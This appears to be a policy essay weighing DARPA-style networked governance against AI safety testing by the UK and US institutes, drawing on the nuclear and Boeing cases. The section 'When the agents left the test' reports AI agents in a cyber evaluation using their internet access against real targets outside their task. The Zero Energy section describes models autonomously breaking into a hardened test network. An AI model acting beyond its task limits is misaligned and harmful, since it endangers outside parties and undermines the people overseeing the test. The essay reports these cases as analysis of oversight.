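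Project leaders also lost much of their freedom. Under Tether, DARPA tied funding to go/no-go reviews. A team had to produce agreed technical results within a fixed period, typically six to nine months, or lose its funding. Many programmes no longer accepted universities or small start-ups as lead contractors, so these groups had to join teams led by established companies.

| | 1992–2001 | 2001–2008 |
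|---|---|---|
| Main recipients | Leading scientists, mostly at universities | Teams of established companies, start-ups and universities |
| Who could lead a project | Anyone | In many programmes, established companies only |
| Control over progress | Few checks against targets | Go/no-go reviews of agreed results |
| Who met at workshops | Scientists from separate institutions | Competing companies and their partners |
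| Whom DARPA's backing helped to convince | Companies and other public funders | Other firms in a divided industry |

The Ultraperformance Nanophotonic Intrachip Communications (UNIC) programme, on optical links inside computer chips, shows how the new system worked. In the first nine months, teams had to build and demonstrate tiny silicon devices that handle light. They then had two years to design networks out of these devices and convince the microprocessor industry that the technology was credible, with measurable milestones every six months. Fuchs lists four lead contractors for this second phase: HP, IBM, Sun and MIT, the only university. Only Sun is listed for the third phase, which was worth $44 million.

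Scientists had good reason to complain about these reforms. A researcher who must show results every few months will avoid questions that might take five years to answer. But Fuchs found that the programme managers worked much as before. They still asked researchers for ideas, funded several approaches to a problem, and made the recipients present to each other. The advisory bodies also survived, although she could not establish whether their membership had changed, because she had no access to summaries of the Council's summer conferences for the Tether years.

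The same processes had different effects because different people took part. Workshops in the 1990s got scientists to reveal work they might have kept to themselves, while workshops under Tether let companies agree, openly or tacitly, on where the industry should go. Companies needed a way to do this because many large ones had cut back their research laboratories and computer production was now split among many specialised firms. One industry interviewee said that nobody could make anything happen alone any more and that "you have to convince your competition this is the right thing to do".

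A university professor who had attended one of these workshops was much more critical. He angrily told Fuchs that the companies were all talking to each other and all doing the same thing. He had a point, because sharing information early can save an industry much wasted effort but can also lead everybody to abandon an unfashionable idea at once. Fuchs gives more weight to the benefits of coordination, and her interviews cannot show which ideas the companies dropped.

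### Connecting people or choosing where they go

Much of the research on networked states treats officials roughly as matchmakers. The political scientist Chris Ansell, who studied regional development in Western Europe, described the state as a "liaison or broker" that creates networks and strengthens the people in them. In most of the cases Fuchs reviewed, officials helped firms in industrialising countries catch up, or helped small manufacturers in rich countries improve what they already did. The officials spread knowledge and built trust, but left the firms to decide what to develop.

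In sociology, a broker, as Ronald Burt defined the term, is the only link between otherwise disconnected people. A boundary spanner connects different fields or organisations but need not be the only person who does so. Fuchs thinks that a programme manager is sometimes one and sometimes the other, and that neither term covers the whole job. She uses "embedded network governance" to describe the rest, in which programme managers deliberately change which researchers know each other to move technology in a direction that serves DARPA's goals.

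They could influence that direction without giving orders, most obviously by choosing which themes to fund, but also by writing conditions into calls for proposals. In a programme on silicon photonics, one manager required every team to use a manufacturing process that ordinary chip foundries could handle. He did not want someone to produce the world's best result in a basement with a method the industry could never adopt. He said he never told companies whom to work with, but worded the call so that they would form the right teams themselves.

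Fuchs argues that this differs from picking winners, and her interviews largely support her. One manager persuaded the director to let him fund six teams because he did not know which technology would succeed, or whether any would. He pointed out that if he had funded only four and they had all failed, he might have left out the two that would have worked. Another manager paid IBM and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, to pursue competing ways of putting a thin layer of silicon on an insulator, and both worked.

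However, someone eventually has to choose. In UNIC, the field narrowed to a single lead contractor, and its rivals did not get that contractor's funding. DARPA differed from a ministry that picks winners mainly in when it chose and on what evidence. Its managers waited until several teams had built something, whereas the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project chose a type of computer at the start and kept to it for ten years.

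The contrast with Japan is limited, because MITI also consulted firms at length. But a single DARPA official could act within days on what he heard, without waiting for a committee to agree.

### What a network state needs to know and have

In the networked model, unlike the bureaucratic one, officials do not have to know at the start what the successful technology will look like, because they expect to find out by working with firms and researchers. One programme manager told Fuchs that he would never have proposed a programme if researchers had no ideas for meeting DARPA's challenge, but that he "just didn't know" which ideas would work.

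Even so, he knew what the challenge was. The military wanted more computing power, and everyone in the industry could use Moore's Law to estimate how much faster chips should become. The semiconductor industry also published a roadmap of the problems it would have to solve. DARPA's managers were much less sure how to reach the goal than what the goal was, and they could usually recognise success when a team achieved it. The study gives no example of officials who first had to discover what to worry about.

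The model assumes that a government needs only a few officials if they have technical standing, money and discretion. Standing matters because leading scientists will not talk to an official who cannot understand their answers. DARPA's managers usually came from the research community themselves. Fuchs describes how researchers bring their news to a former colleague who now has money to give, which makes the manager better informed than any single researcher. Discretion matters because a manager who needs months of approvals cannot fund work the day after seeing a promising graph.

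DARPA's small staff somewhat understates what the model costs. The agency could manage with about 100 people because thousands of others at universities, companies and defence laboratories did the research, and it had a great deal of money to offer them. AISI and CAISI, which look like possible instances of this model in AI testing, can offer developers nothing comparable. AISI has about as many technical staff as DARPA had employees in 2010, but its yearly budget is a small fraction of DARPA's.

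DARPA also seldom depended on any one company. If IBM had turned down the silicon-germanium money, the manager would still have had Fitzgerald and Woo. Having alternatives gave him an independence that didn't come from his character or legal powers, and the model implicitly relies on it.

### Wary firms, dependent firms and a single office

Some companies were wary of DARPA funding. An employee of one established computer maker said the company as a whole had "shied away from government funding", although its laboratories took a little. He thought the results had never had commercial value for the company, even if they were useful to the industry. The founder of a start-up worried that defence money would distract him from developing products. He thought DARPA was a great partner for anyone planning ten years ahead, but he needed revenue sooner.

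These complaints are compatible with Fuchs's argument that DARPA is good at coordinating long-term technology and that industry does not look to it for short-term help. But they show that willing cooperation has limits. Firms took part when the agency's interests overlapped with their own, which was often not the case for a busy company with a product to launch. The start-up later changed its mind and joined an established company's DARPA team.

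Other firms may become too reliant on the state. Studies of industrial policy have long warned of dependence on public money, and DARPA's managers said they wanted to avoid it. Fuchs cites a National Academy of Sciences study of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives federal research money to small companies. The study found that recipients were good at meeting the government's goals but often failed to survive in the long run or to sell what they had developed. Under Tether, start-ups depended on an established partner as well as on DARPA. Fuchs could not yet tell which of them would become reliant on the state.

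Firms can also influence officials. One start-up founder said that he and his colleagues talked to DARPA's managers, who "got excited about this project" and created a programme around the idea. This may be the network working as intended, with officials acting on a good idea, or it may be a company getting the government to adopt its own plans. DARPA partly guarded against the latter by bringing other companies and universities into the programme, so that the firm with the original idea had to work alongside rivals and pass the same reviews. The study does not test how well this worked, and outsiders would find it hard to judge when the decisive conversations go unrecorded.

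Another founder valued DARPA because outsiders took its funding as evidence that a technology was sound. Venture capitalists, he said, "will lie through their teeth" about what their companies can do, so a third party's approval is worth having. A programme manager is a more credible judge than an investor, but not a disinterested one, since he chose the project, persuaded his director to pay for it, and will look foolish if it fails.

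All of this evidence comes from DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office and its work on one family of technologies. The office dealt with an industry that had a long history of taking defence money, a shared roadmap and several companies able to do the work. DARPA also had a powerful customer in the military. Fuchs shows convincingly that the managers' habits survived a director who changed almost everything around them, which makes it less likely that the habits depended on one leader's personality. Her interviews provide no evidence on whether those habits would survive in an industry where two or three companies hold all the important knowledge and do not need the government's money.

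## Whether models made to promote technology can serve to test it

The case for testing AI models through a DARPA-style network rests on three claims: researchers do not yet know how to make good safety tests, so making them requires innovation; developers hold most of the knowledge this work needs; and developers gain enough from sharing that knowledge to do so willingly. If all three are true, technically trained officials who work alongside developers should get better tests than a central body that sets its targets in advance.

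The claim about willingness is the weakest, but the other two are also only partly true.

### How immature the science of testing is

Test results from before a model's release often poorly predict how it will behave afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evaluation gap". In one study it cites, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, they scored about as well as more reliable models.

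Many benchmarks are also poorly made. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and that slightly under half had no argument or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from the same review that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

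People increasingly use models for long tasks with many steps, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 per cent of the safety benchmarks it surveyed relied on a single exchange with the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5–20 percentage points between test formats. A government that wrote a safety score into law would therefore have to specify the format too, and might still choose one that was a poor guide to real use.

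Some of these faults can be fixed without innovation. Statistical tests already exist, and a central standards body could require evaluators to report uncertainty and define what they measure. It is harder to decide what counts as dangerous behaviour and to create a realistic situation in which a model might show it. These look like the sort of problems DARPA's managers dealt with, except that they could usually tell when a team had succeeded.

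Evaluators may be getting closer to that position. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a developer simulates a model's future use, predicts how often the model will misbehave, and compares the prediction with what users later encounter. The method is hardest to apply when a model uses tools, because the evaluator may have to recreate outside systems that change as the model works. It also depends on realistic records of how people use models, and developers have most of those.

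### What developers know and what they cannot decide

Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development, and how it did on internal tests. Outsiders can't learn these things by building their own version, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. They know least about models that are never released to the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies were doing so.

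This is good evidence for hands-on access, but it does not show that developers should choose every target, because technical knowledge cannot settle how much risk the public should have to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found formal risk analysis and thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but he based it on the risks that people already accept in daily life. Governments have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI. The complaint is somewhat out of date for cyber-attacks, for which US officials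 now have a classified threshold, but it still applies to most other dangers. A network of officials and developers might be the best body to design a test and still have no right to decide what result is acceptable.

### Why a developer might refuse

Companies had a reason to work with DARPA because it gave them a chance at a grant. With safety testing, a company can benefit from refusing, since it saves time and may avoid bad results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

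Past promises offer limited protection. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of several kinds of AI governance, found that the voluntary commitments of frontier developers had the weakest institutional design, although they cover the most capable systems. In one of its examples, Anthropic revised its own safety policy without consulting government bodies or outside safety researchers.

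The most obvious reason for a developer to agree to government testing is early warning, since a company would rather hear about a dangerous flaw before launch than after an accident. But it can look for the flaw itself, or hire a private evaluator who will keep it confidential. Early warning favours a government test only when officials know something the company doesn't, as they may about chemical weapons. It is a much weaker reason to let officials test whether a model deceives its operators, since the developer probably knows more about that than they do.

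Officials can also offer developers help with security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, concludes that AI companies face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle alone. The participants ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among all priorities. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but the need is real. Stix and colleagues propose that developers be open about their internal systems in exchange for energy and better protection.

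Offering developers protection in exchange for accepting tests would give officials something to withhold, as DARPA could withhold money. I doubt they could withhold much protection in practice, because a government that fears the theft of a powerful model wants it well guarded whether or not its owner accepts tests. Any developer would notice this, which would weaken the government's bargaining position.

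Reputation gives developers another reason to cooperate. Buyers trust an outside judge more than a company's own claims, and one start-up founder told Fuchs that he valued DARPA's backing for this reason. But a developer that refuses a test loses reputation only if its customers find out. If refusals are public, customers can take them as a sign that the developer expected to do badly, so even a developer that expects a middling result has reason to take part.

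A developer may also cooperate hoping that lawmakers will then see no need for stricter rules. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises the concern that voluntary ties between industry and government may reduce support for effective regulation. If they do, a successful partnership gradually removes the threat of regulation, which is one reason developers stay in it.

All these reasons are strongest when a developer expects to pass or needs help with a danger it does not understand, and weakest when a result might stop a profitable launch. The argument for the network model therefore holds for designing tests, where central direction would settle too much too early. It doesn't show that developers will submit to the tests or that anyone will act on the results.

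### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, both to promote commercial reactors and to protect the public from their dangers. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these functions proved incompatible within one agency.

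The conflict showed within two years. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more complex design than usual, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. The commissioners granted a conditional permit on 2 August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program". The AEC also refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

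Congress considered splitting the agency, but committee staff advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Instead, a 1957 law gave the expert panel a statutory basis, made its reports on licences public and required public hearings on reactor applications.

These reforms did not stop the AEC from hiding bad test results. In late 1970 and early 1971 its researchers tested the emergency cooling that should keep a reactor core from melting if a pipe breaks. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching it. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was worrying but not conclusive. The AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. At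 the time, power companies wanted licences faster, and the AEC was seeking President Nixon's support for the fast breeder reactor. It had already diverted money to the breeder from safety research on existing reactors.

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the agency regulating it should be separate from the one promoting it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate research and development agency began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

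The AEC had expertise and paid attention to safety. Its own advisers warned about safety in 1956, and it paid for the experiments that later embarrassed it. The problem was that the leaders who decided what to do with the findings also had a programme to protect. AISI and CAISI are not in quite the same position, because they do not license models, but both belong to government departments that want the AI industry to grow.

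### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on manufacturers for part of its checking. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives confirmed on the FAA's behalf that aircraft systems and designs met its requirements. The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one on 10 March 2019, together killing 346 people. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

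The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. Six months earlier, the House Transportation Committee (2020) had pointed to "inherent conflicts of interest" among the authorized representatives. It documented several cases, quoted by AirInsight, in which representatives failed to give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer.

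Delegation explains why some information never left Boeing. But FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Delegation does not explain that conduct, which is closer to what the AEC did in 1956, and hiring more experts would not have prevented it.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff took this as evidence that the regulations were at fault. The case is weaker evidence against close cooperation in general, because the same staff acknowledged that aviation safety had improved significantly over the previous two decades, and the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers then too.

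DARPA's programme managers also came from the field they oversaw, but they worked for the agency while overseeing it, whereas Boeing's representatives stayed on Boeing's payroll. A developer's own safety team is in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, however honest its members are.

### Four roles of the state

A state can be a developer's partner, working with it on tests and sharing information. It can also be a customer that buys its models, a regulator that sets rules and punishes breaches, or an owner of the company or of something essential to it. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was partner, regulator and owner at once, since it subsidised reactor research, licensed the reactors and lent companies government-owned nuclear fuel.

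| Roles held together | Effect on testing |
|---|---|
| Partner and customer | Mostly compatible, unless the state is in a hurry to use the model |
| Partner and regulator | Conflict: the developer may confide less, and officials may go easy to keep access |
| Partner and owner | Full access, but no outside check |
| Customer and regulator | Conflict: blocking a model may cost the state a tool it wants |
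| Customer and owner | Little conflict over access, but pressure to find the product good |
| Regulator and owner | Severe conflict: a bad result damages the state's own property |

The usual remedy for the conflict between partnering with developers and regulating them is to give the two roles to separate bodies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that the institutes can work better with companies if other agencies do the regulating, though it also describes advantages in keeping technical expertise and regulatory power together. If a separate institute passes its findings to the regulator, developers have almost as much reason to be guarded as before, but if it doesn't, the regulator has to decide without the best evidence.

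Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the push for rapid military use of AI is lowering the safety thresholds that defence systems have to meet. As a customer, an army has its own reasons to want reliable equipment and may test a model harder than its developer did, but it has less reason to look for dangers to other people.

### What embedded autonomy would demand of an evaluator

An evaluator who works closely with developers needs some protection from them, and pay is the simplest place to start. Public money should cover the evaluator's salary and computing, so that a developer cannot punish an unfavorable report by ending a contract. The salary also has to be high enough to attract people whom developers would want to hire, or the government will face the recruitment problem that congressional staff foresaw in 1956.

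Conflicts of interest that arise from people's careers are harder to deal with. *Both eyes open* (2023) points out that the people qualified to work for a regulator often come from the industry and share its networks, which can lead to group-think about the risks. Companies may also find ways to reward helpful officials. A ban on hiring from developers would remove much of the expertise that makes the network model attractive. More practical rules would bar evaluators from owning shares in the companies they test and from testing a recent employer's models, and would make them wait before joining a developer they have assessed.

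Evaluators also need the right to publish without the consent of the developer or ministers. They would have to leave out details that could help an attacker and allow time for repairs before publishing. They should be able to name the tests that a developer refused, because otherwise refusing has few consequences for the developer. The 1957 nuclear reforms are a useful precedent, though the cooling experiments show that an agency can still suppress findings that the law does not require it to release.

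Finally, an evaluator must be able to turn down a test that allows too little time or access, and to refuse to approve a model when the evidence is poor. The AEC and FAA cases suggest that evaluators need to be able to refuse their own superiors too, which is one reason to worry about White House influence over CAISSI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal "safe harbors" to keep developers from suing good-faith testers or closing their accounts. Developers could promise much the same by contract before any law required it. Such a promise would protect an evaluator who reported a dangerous flaw in one model, but the developer could still decline to hand over the next one.

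## Voluntary testing partnerships in the United Kingdom and the United States

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to give them access. Most leading developers have agreed, and AISI in particular has found serious weaknesses in their models. It is harder to show that a finding led a developer to change a particular model before its launch. In September 2026 AISI learned that its access could depend on the White House as well as on the companies.

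### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 agreements

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models, including before release. The agreement was not legally binding, so AISI had to secure access from each company separately. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says in its annual report that the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026).

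The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These were memorandums of understanding, in which each side states what it intends to do. The institute went on testing models after the change of president and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Observers had expected it to turn from AI safety towards speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The two agreements also remained in place, though CAISI renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

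On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A day earlier, news organisations had reported that the White House was considering executive action on cybersecurity and some form of clearance for new models before release. Voluntary testing was therefore growing while officials were discussing stricter rules. The timing doesn't show that the companies signed to prevent such rules, because the negotiations must have begun before those reports.

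Outsiders can learn little about how the agreements work in practice. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website in the same month, without explanation. The British government also says little about its testing. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, faced a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. He replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This discretion probably helps AISI keep the companies' trust, but it also lets a developer skip a test without its customers finding out.

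### What the developers agree to

CAISI's agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release and to do other research with the developers. They also let CAISI test models with weakened safeguards and in classified settings, and they involve other parts of the government. Experts from several agencies sit on the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to address AI and national security, and evaluators regularly give feedback through it, according to NIST. A small institute can therefore draw on specialists it could not afford to employ.

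The developers get the test results and a main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems, a role that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave to CAISI. NIST hopes that sharing information will lead to "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, but the company decides whether to fix them, delay the launch or go ahead anyway. NIST also wants the agreements to improve the government's understanding of international competition in AI, a purpose that has little to do with whether a given model is safe.

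The British arrangements are similar and in some cases go further. AISI says its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models and let it support their safety decisions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced joint research with AISI on explainability (working out why a model gives a particular answer), alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends) and the effects of AI on society. In the same announcement, the company described a government trial of a planning tool that uses Google's Gemini. The British government was therefore testing Google's models, doing research with the company and trying out its product at the same time.

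By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This figure is not comparable with DSIT's count of more than 30 models, because an institute may evaluate one model several times. NIST does not say how many of these evaluations took place early enough to affect a launch.

### Zero Energy

AISI's published cyber tests are the best evidence of what testers can learn from this kind of access. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in. It then built a series of harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026.

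Zero Energy imitates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security. The network has three separate domains for office work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a machine outside those domains, without a login for any of them. Its goal was to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that would give it control of the research domain. AISI gave it no further guidance and had not planted a route for it to find.

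OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at a UK cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took five hours and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

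These results surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The two successful models did original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools.

AISI also listed many reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. It had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well on the simulated machines. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network had no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

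AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models' abilities, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human helper might have improved their performance. It applies less well to real networks, because the router error and the lack of defenders made the test network easier to break into than AISI had intended.

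Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the two Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They probably are, but Mythos Preview took a different test. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the same network as the Astra models and failed, so comparing it with them gives better evidence of rapid progress.

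The findings came too late to affect the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which had been public since September. AISI had also tested that model before release, but the Zero Energy results were mainly useful to network defenders. The NCSC told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, fix vulnerabilities within hours and disconnect old systems they cannot properly monitor. It also warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. A government can act on advice like this without the developer's consent, though it needed that consent to run the test.

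### When the agents left the test

AISI's August 2026 report on unsanctioned agent actions described a cyber evaluation meant to measure how well AI agents could hack. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have the same tools. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets outside their task. This gave AISI unplanned evidence about how the agents behave when a task's limits are poorly enforced.

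AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and brought in the NCSC to help strengthen its security. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a reassessment of how AISI designs them. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work in the last week of September. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, so the accident reduced AISI's capacity during a busy month for new models.

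The incident weakens any simple argument that a government body can run dangerous tests more safely than a company. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar accidents in 2026. However, AISI published what had happened and told other testers what it had changed, which is useful because several organisations were making the same mistake.

### Weak safeguards and what developers did about them

By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some of these findings appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none from CAISI.

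Transformer treats this as a sign that AISI has been better at the work than CAISI. AISI does have more staff, but system cards are an imperfect measure because developers write them and may leave out findings from classified tests. CAISI's own reports might have settled the question, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing them.

Officials say that developers act on what AISI tells them. An AISI computer scientist told The Star that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan says that AISI works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models come into wide use. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that early access to Mythos and Fable had allowed AISI to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial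 Intelligence* (2026).

Given these statements, testing has probably improved some safeguards. But none of them describes a flaw in a particular model that the developer fixed before launch, or mentions whether AISI tested the fix. The system cards do list specific vulnerabilities, but that alone doesn't show that the developer fixed them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether AISI usually prevents serious problems or mostly finds flaws that the developer would have fixed anyway.

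The interventions that visibly changed a release in 2026 came from parts of the US government other than CAISI. Officials delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, and they imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI had little say in either decision, although it seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, according to Transformer.

### Budgets and staff

Official British figures help to show which estimate of the funding gap is better, almost six times or about eight. In *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, published in October 2025, DSIT allocated the institute £240 million over a four-year spending period, or £60 million a year if the department spread it evenly.

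At about $1.33 to the pound, that is roughly $80 million, eight times CAISI's regular allocation of $10 million. The lower estimate also counts CAISI's government loan, which covers only two years, so the higher estimate better reflects the lasting gap.

The funding gap between AISI and CAISI is likely to grow. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, but does not give the period the money covers. If it covers the same four years as the earlier settlement, AISI would receive an average of £90 million a year, about twelve times CAISI's regular allocation.

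Congress has considered giving CAISI more money and a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, as it stood in July 2026, would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million and write its role into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish. A more ambitious draft bill would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors had not introduced it by then. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A company might want a competent tester for good reasons, or it might prefer a friendly institute to a regulator. Either way, the request suggests that developers don't see CAISI as much of a threat.

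CAISI probably has a few dozen staff, judging by Transformer's comparison with AISI. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, heads CAISI's work on AI safety. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

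*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI pays less than private companies but still attracts good people. AISI also benefits from close ties to the NCSC, whose staff contributed to Zero Energy and helped after the August accident. Some of its advantage over CAISI therefore comes from the rest of the British government and does not appear in AISI's budget.

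### How well Block's four tasks describe the institutes

AISI is best suited to facilitation, which means removing practical obstacles. Inspect, its free software for building and running evaluations, is popular with other national institutes and with independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry's standard tool and make it cheaper to start a testing company. They also want AISI to help set requirements for testing AI in sensitive public services, so that Britain's accreditation body could certify companies that meet them. This would go beyond AISI's present role in security research, and ministers would have to decide to widen that role.

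The institutes also often connect other organisations. CAISI convenes experts from different agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce, and AISI brought a private security company and the NCSC together to build Zero Energy. Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. But each testing agreement is between an institute and one company, unlike DARPA's workshops for rival researchers.

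Targeted resourcing fits less well. AISI has more than £15 million for research grants, which exceeds CAISI's regular yearly budget. DARPA paid the researchers and companies whose work it wanted to influence, whereas AISI's grants go to outside research teams. These grants may produce better safety methods, but they give AISI no influence over the developers it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder because they worry this would overstretch its technical staff.

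CAISI has asked the public for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely, and companies know which office to approach. The difficulty is that AISI and CAISI have to make the most important requests themselves, asking a handful of companies for something that nobody else can supply.

None of the four tasks includes reporting a bad result to the developer or the public. AISI has done some of this, as the system cards show. But neither Block's tasks nor the institutes' agreements cover what should happen if a developer disagrees with a finding and launches the model anyway.

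### The White House's request to test first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, which had received earlier Mythos and Fable models before release. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. ITPro describes Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that AISI did not receive before release.

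On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Mint suggests that Anthropic was already following the request when it withheld Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but the date of the request is unclear.

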